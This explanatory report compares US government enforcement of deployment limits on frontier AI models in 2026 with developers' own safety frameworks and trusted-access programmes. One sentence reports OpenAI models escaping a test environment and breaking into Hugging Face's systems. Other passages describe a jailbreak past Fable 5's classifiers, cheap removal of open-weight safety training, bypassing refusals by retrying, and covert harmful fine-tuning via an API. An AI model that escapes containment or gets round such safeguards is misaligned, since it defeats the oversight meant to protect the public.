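# Government Enforcement of Deployment Limits on Frontier AI Models Compared with Developer Self-Governance

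## What a deployment limit is and who can impose one

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of vetted users. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* puts its reach at hundreds of millions of people. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the department most likely relied on export control law, which the government had never before enforced to control access to an AI model.

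Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Until 2026, the companies that build such models mostly decided when to release them, to whom, and with what safeguards. A deployment limit is any restriction on these choices, or on whether a released model stays available, whoever imposes it. Under self-governance, the developer writes the limit, applies it and can change it alone. The European Union and China already bound developers by law, and in June 2026 the US government began to set limits too. Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

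### Four kinds of limit

The simplest deployment limit is to keep a model in-house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's Flamingo as its example of a fully closed model, which outside users cannot interact with.

A developer that releases a model can still choose who may use it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Releasing a model only to vetted users is known as trusted access, and developers also do it on their own initiative. Anthropic, for example, had given Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

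A deployment limit can also restrict what a model will do. Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. General customers got Fable 5 with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. When a classifier flags a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. Vetted users got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Attackers try to get past safeguards with prompting methods called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

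Finally, a developer can withdraw a model that people already use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) observed that neither had been out long enough for other products to depend on it. They worried that companies would be less willing to pull a model once many applications relied on it.

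Many restrictions fall between full service and withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues' toolbox for models already in use includes bans on high-stakes applications, limits on the tools a model can operate, and caps on how many prompts customers may send in an hour. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap, which makes self-directed AI agents practical for the first time, and opposition forces use the agents to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it had approved in advance.

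A limit on who may use a model can also lead to its full withdrawal. In its June order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for all users. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily but may not know who reaches the model through another firm's application. They also pointed out that a developer with a list of approved users can keep serving them while shutting out everyone else. How precisely a limit can target users therefore depends partly on what the developer knows about its customers.

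### Why the weights decide what anyone can enforce

The measures a developer takes after launch work only if it still controls the running model. Whether it does depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and people use the model over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them.

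Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options for releasing a model, between full secrecy and full openness. People can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own interface. Software companies can connect their products to Claude 4 through an API. OpenAI's customers can also fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further for a particular purpose. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4, from Meta, or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and some developers also publish their training data and code. For enforcement, the important difference is between GPT-5 and Llama 4, because a developer that lets people download a model no longer has sole possession of its weights.

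Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a model's host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy someone else has downloaded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes the same view in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and describes the loss as permanent.

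This is why one letter to one company could take Fable 5 offline, while no letter could do the same to Llama 4. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

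The safeguards that a developer trains into a model are released with its weights, but they are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Sometimes the safeguards can be bypassed without being removed. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the altered versions that other people make from it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model seems to work better. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defences after training, although useful abilities may suffer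 too. The developer of an open-weight model thus has to settle nearly every limit before release.

The contrast between open-weight and hosted release is not absolute. The largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API until it acted on harmful instructions. OpenAI could revoke access in such a case, but not if a thief copied the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind.

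Many users value the permanence of open weights. AISI lists among the benefits that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that an organisation runs itself, and that the organisation never has to send its data back to the provider. An order like the one of 12 June would not have interrupted a company's use of downloaded weights on its own machines.

### Where a limit can take hold in the supply chain

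Most people reach a frontier model through several companies. Cloud companies supply the computing power that developers use to train and run their models, and platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure offer the finished models to business customers. Software companies then build products on these models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues. Downstream organisations are businesses and public bodies whose products or work depend on another company's model. One firm can fill several roles. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and sells access to its models.

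| Link in the chain | Limits it can apply to a hosted model | Limits it can apply once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All four kinds | None on existing copies, beyond what it built in before release |
| Cloud or hosting platform | Refuse a customer; stop offering the model | Delete its own copy; refuse computing power to a customer |
| Software company | Choose its own customers; narrow what its product does | The same, and it can also alter or remove the developer's safeguards |
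| End user | Personal preferences, within everyone else's rules | Whatever the user likes, if the user runs the model |

*Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a hierarchy of instructions for hosted models. The developer's base rules bind everyone below it, the software company adds rules for its own product, and the end user's preferences come last. A firm that sells a medical chatbot can therefore make the model stricter than the developer did, but it cannot lift the developer's prohibitions. The parties do not fully see one another's rules, so a user who meets a refusal may be unable to tell which company's rule caused it.

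Cloud companies are the other obvious point of control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that they can secure model weights, keep records of heavy computing users, verify that customers comply with the rules, and restrict computing power for those who do not. This probably matters most for large open-weight models, since users without their own data centre have to rent computing power to run them. Cloud companies cannot restrict users who run models on their own hardware. Distributing a model through cloud companies can also delay its full return after a restriction ends. When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic scheduled the model's return to its own products for the next day and promised access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

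### Who should decide

Almost any of these limits can come from a company's own policy or a government's demand, and there are three competing positions on who should have the final say. Supporters of developer-set limits would leave the decision to the companies, which know the models best. OpenAI leaned this way when it complied with the request on GPT-5.6 but, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* (2026) reported, objected to making government approval of access the long-term default. Supporters of executive action want officials to use the powers they already have, including export controls, because new legislation may come too late to address a national security threat. On the day it switched its models off, Anthropic argued for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases, with transparent procedures and a basis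 in technical fact.

Toh and Jain write that developers can classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while thresholds in law have authority but are slow and coarse. Executive action is both fast and legally binding. The objection, which Rozenshtein raised against the June letter, is that an agency can act without any settled standard.

The disagreement involves four questions. The first is legal authority, which is unsettled in the United States because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The second is whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which requires a technical judgement. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the Fable 5 jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon, while Anthropic maintained that it had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The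 third is whether officials who can switch off one company's product can avoid using that power to favour a competitor or punish a critic. The fourth is effectiveness, since a limit on one hosted model may achieve little if a rival's model, or one whose weights are already on thousands of private machines, can do the same work.

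## The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026

Anthropic itself set the first limit on its Mythos models in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos could find unknown flaws even in code that human experts had examined for decades, and it could combine several into a working attack without help. Anthropic offered it to organisations through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

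US officials had a say in choosing those organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began with 12 American technology and financial firms, then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked.

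The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched Fable 5. If that is right, the jailbreak that prompted the June order was probably not the only reason for it. Some officials already doubted that Anthropic could be trusted to choose its own users.

### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

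Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan base their account of what followed on two sources familiar with Amazon. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

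On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

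Anthropic could not keep the models running for Americans just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Under the deemed-export standard, giving a foreign person inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. The company would have had to check users' nationality, but it had no system for doing so and no time to build one, because the June 12 order took effect immediately.

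Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks gave the administration's version in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted model. He said the government warned Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

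Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In a statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known.

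Anthropic had also reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis for the order, so its complaint about verbal evidence concerned only what the government had supplied. Its later account, posted on 30 June, was slightly less favourable to the company than its first. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had not only identified a flaw but also produced code showing how to exploit it. It maintained that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

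The accounts agree that officials demanded a fix or a withdrawal before Lutnick's letter arrived, but they conflict on how much notice this gave Anthropic and how the company responded. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the demand that it saw Fable as a national security threat. The source also said Anthropic spent the time before the letter arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models allowed the same thing. Sacks may be describing this argument when he speaks of a refusal. If so, the two sides disagree more about whether 90 minutes was a fair chance to comply than about what happened on Friday afternoon.

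It is also uncertain how long Anthropic had known about the flaw. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, but Fortune (2026) had reported three days earlier that the date of Amazon's first contact was unclear. The date matters because Anthropic would have had more opportunity to act if it had learned of the flaw several days before the deadline rather than on the day itself.

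Some observers thought that Anthropic had invited the order. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Others saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Neither reading can be confirmed from the public record. Still, Girnus's argument suggests that developers have a reason to be less candid, because explaining why they are restricting a model also gives officials reasons to restrict it further.

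### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and by Sunday 14 June they were meeting White House officials. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current techniques.

The government made its first concession two weeks after the order, on the model with fewer safeguards. In a letter dated Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them US organisations. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. This order of events makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the technology. Officials could examine a short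 list of Mythos users, but for Fable they had to rely on the safeguards to prevent misuse by the general public.

Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to get this first clearance, but the company had been working with the government on a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on Wednesday 1 July. When it announced the return, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and international partners.

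The controls ended on conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, sets out the terms of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. The "changed circumstances" condition is very broad, since it would allow new controls even if Anthropic had kept every commitment. The terms also reach further than the original order, which covered two named models and did not address later ones.

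Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments the same day. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government testing and research. It presented much of this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation with government testers, but after Lutnick's letter, cooperation was also a condition for keeping its models on the market.

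News reports give different lengths for the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks, while Sobhan gives about three. Other sources say 18 or 19 days, and both figures are correct. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, the order took effect on 12 June and was revoked on 30 June, 18 days later. Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on for users the next day. The table shows the number of days from the first date to the second, and includes OpenAI's restricted launch for comparison.

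| What is counted | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 in force | 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 barred to all partners, until the first clearance | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 restricted to preview partners | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to around 20 companies.

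OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios reports that the government approved the partners, as do Wingrove and Metz. The difference matters because a company that only tells officials who its customers are still chooses them itself. Axios's account is more convincing because it lists customer-by-customer approval among the restrictions that surprised OpenAI.

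The request covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, a mid-priced model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI rated Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already public. The preview therefore restricted access to Terra, whose general performance was not new, as well as to Sol, which was a real advance.

OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This safety framework is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards required before release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its own reasons for a phased release, citing the limits of such tests and the size of the advance over earlier models. It would probably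 have staggered the launch to some extent without the government's request, though perhaps less severely.

OpenAI complied with the request, but said in the same announcement that the process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and international partners. It called its cooperation a short-term step towards a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Anthropic had received a binding order after its launch and had to take a product away from existing customers, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch and most of its customers only had to wait.

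The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions on Thursday 9 July. A White House official disputed this account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

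The official was right about the formal position, since Executive Order 14409 of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. The statement is much harder to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI had said publicly that it was restricting the model at the government's request and that it disliked the arrangement, and it announced the broad launch on the same day that its clearance was reported. The government's involvement also seems to have affected more than the date. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He praised the government's technical abilities. It is not clear what the changes were, so it is impossible to say whether they made the model safer.

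### How the government handled later releases

The repeatable process that OpenAI wanted was developed under the executive order, which had called for a voluntary framework allowing developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank considers the process voluntary in name only and calls it de facto licensing, meaning that developers need government consent to release a model although no law requires it.

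Officials briefed selected companies on the framework that month. Companies still had questions about how long a review would take and who would have access to their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through a federal review, but the known delay came from OpenAI. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after a July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It kept one large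 training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did reach the Critical level and that its strengthened safeguards were good enough for release.

Altman confirmed the government's review the next day. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quoted him calling it a "productive process" and reported that he noted it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

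OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary of Astra's safety measures published that day, does not mention the federal review. There is no public evidence that the review changed the model or delayed its release, but this is only weak evidence that it had no effect. The framework is secret, and OpenAI could have let officials test Astra during the weeks when it was already delaying the model, in which case the review would not have caused a visible delay.

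OpenAI assessed Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet the planned wait between its first release and general access was only a matter of days, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6. This was possibly because the government had settled its procedure by then and could finish its work before the launch. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards considerably in the meantime.

Anthropic's later launches had no known government delay either. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes much the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply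 for Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Officials may well have tested these models before their release, given what Anthropic promised in June, but no published finding or condition shows what part they played. Anthropic had adopted the division between a guarded public model and a less restricted one for vetted users before the June 12 order, so the government cannot be credited with it.

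Google's Gemini 4 is a less clear case. On 30 September, Google gave the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process and would expand access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. Google gave no date for a public release, according to *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

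The earlier delays seem to have had other causes. Google's chief executive had promised a major model for June, and Axios reported in July that it had not appeared partly because of poor morale at Google DeepMind. The restricted launch in September could have been Google's own precaution, a result of the federal review, or both. Developers were willing to stop releases themselves by then. Mills also notes that OpenAI had recently said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues.

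## The case for limits set by the developers themselves

AI companies held back their own models years before any government told them to. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the whole model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a replica they had built.

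As models improved, governments asked developers for voluntary commitments. Seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made such commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. The commitments included testing new models before release, partly with outside experts, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries went further. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Neither agreement included a penalty, so much of the later argument was about whether a company would keep a promise that only it could enforce, especially when keeping it meant falling behind a competitor.

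The Trump administration returned to the same method on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Each company should monitor its models, have a separate internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of all three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

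### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are more specific than these pledges. They specify how to test for a dangerous ability, which safeguards each test result calls for, and how those safeguards affect the decision to release the model. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example.

The company first defines which abilities would worry it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each area has two thresholds. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that a model with "High" capability would widen existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability would open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws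 in many well-defended real systems without human help.

Staff then test the model against the threshold. Sol never completed a working attack on its own in the browser tests, so OpenAI placed it below Critical. This finding holds only for the test conditions, and someone with better tools or more patience might have got further.

The result determines which safeguards the company needs, and when. A High model needs them before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. Because Sol was below Critical, OpenAI could continue developing it and had to satisfy itself only that the safeguards for release were sufficient. It trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, added automated checks that ran as the model wrote its answers, and set up reviews of accounts that repeatedly triggered those checks. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100,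 a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

In the last step under the Preparedness Framework, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework did not require an outsider's consent to Sol's release, and the government's request to limit the preview was separate from the framework.

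Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its protections for such models at least as strong as they are now. These protections include safety classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The other thresholds cover novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research.

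None of Anthropic's four published thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although hacking ability was the company's reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April and the main concern behind the June 12 order. Anthropic therefore set the year's most disputed deployment limit by its own judgement rather than by those thresholds.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk reports and any release plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

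Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds in its tests that should trigger before a model reaches a "critical capability level". If a model reaches that level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before release. Google may skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

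| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a cyber threshold | No | Yes, two levels | Yes, one level |
| Who approves a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function", not named |
| Whether a rival's conduct can lower the bar | Yes, but the board and the Trust must approve if this plays a major role | Yes, if OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | Yes, weaker safeguards on a comparable public model can count in favour of release |
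| Who can change the framework | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Corporate governance bodies, after a review at least once a year |

Outsiders have a limited role in these arrangements. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. It also commissions an outside check about once a year, but this covers only whether it followed its procedures. Google's framework describes its internal governance in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the latest update overall but calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

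### Trusted access as a company's own choice

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release to everyone may still think some people should have it. The usual example is security, where a model that can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the supplier repair it. Withholding the model from everyone would keep it from defenders too. Anthropic built Project Glasswing on this reasoning.

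OpenAI's tiered programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individual defenders who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they do security work. In April OpenAI also began offering vetted professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less. OpenAI listed differentiated access among its safeguards for Sol, and was working with business customers to match access to the risk of a particular customer, user or task. Anthropic has extended the idea to biology with its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field less restricted versions of its models.

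These programmes show that developers can set finer limits than simply releasing or withholding a model. They also give the developer a lot of discretion over other organisations. The company decides who counts as a defender, and a small firm that has never heard of the programme gets the weaker model. OpenAI objected that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders. Its own tiers also keep those tools from some defenders, though probably from fewer of them and for reasons the company can revise more easily.

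### Why supporters would leave the decision to developers

One argument is that safeguards always need adjusting, and only the developer can adjust them quickly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that every AI model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching, and that finding them is routine. On this view, the normal response to the Fable 5 jailbreak would have been a patch, and withdrawing the model was disproportionate and took a working tool away from the people who repair software. R Street quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought the testers had asked the model the kind of questions "normal defenders would ask".

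The biology safeguards on Fable 5 are an example of such adjustment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The model outperformed experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate a student's question from a weapon-maker's. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, after consulting experts and retraining the classifier, Anthropic released an update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

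This fix came about two months after launch, longer than the days that supporters sometimes speak of. Fable was offline for nearly three weeks of that time, and Anthropic says the work itself took several weeks. That is still much faster than a legislature could rewrite a rule. The episode also suggests why a regulator might struggle to decide which requests a safeguard should catch, since Anthropic worked this out partly by seeing which harmless requests its first attempt had caught.

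OpenAI argues that each week of restricting access to Sol sets defenders back more than attackers, because it considers the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. This argument depends on the balance of abilities in a particular model, and it would be harder to make for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical.

Other supporters focus more on the faults of government enforcement. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody outside the process knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what later made it safe enough. He expects any government vetting of models to bring legal uncertainty, political pressure and capture by the industry. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, proposes instead that developers voluntarily give CAISI any model with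 substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. The government would have time to prepare for new threats but could not withhold approval to win concessions on other matters. Loesel notes that this needs no new law, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been sharing models for such tests since 2024.

These authors oppose executive-branch control more clearly than they support unlimited discretion for companies. Londoño ends by asking Congress for a statutory regime that clearly limits what officials may do. He prefers company-led development within rules, rather than leaving everything to a company's safety framework.

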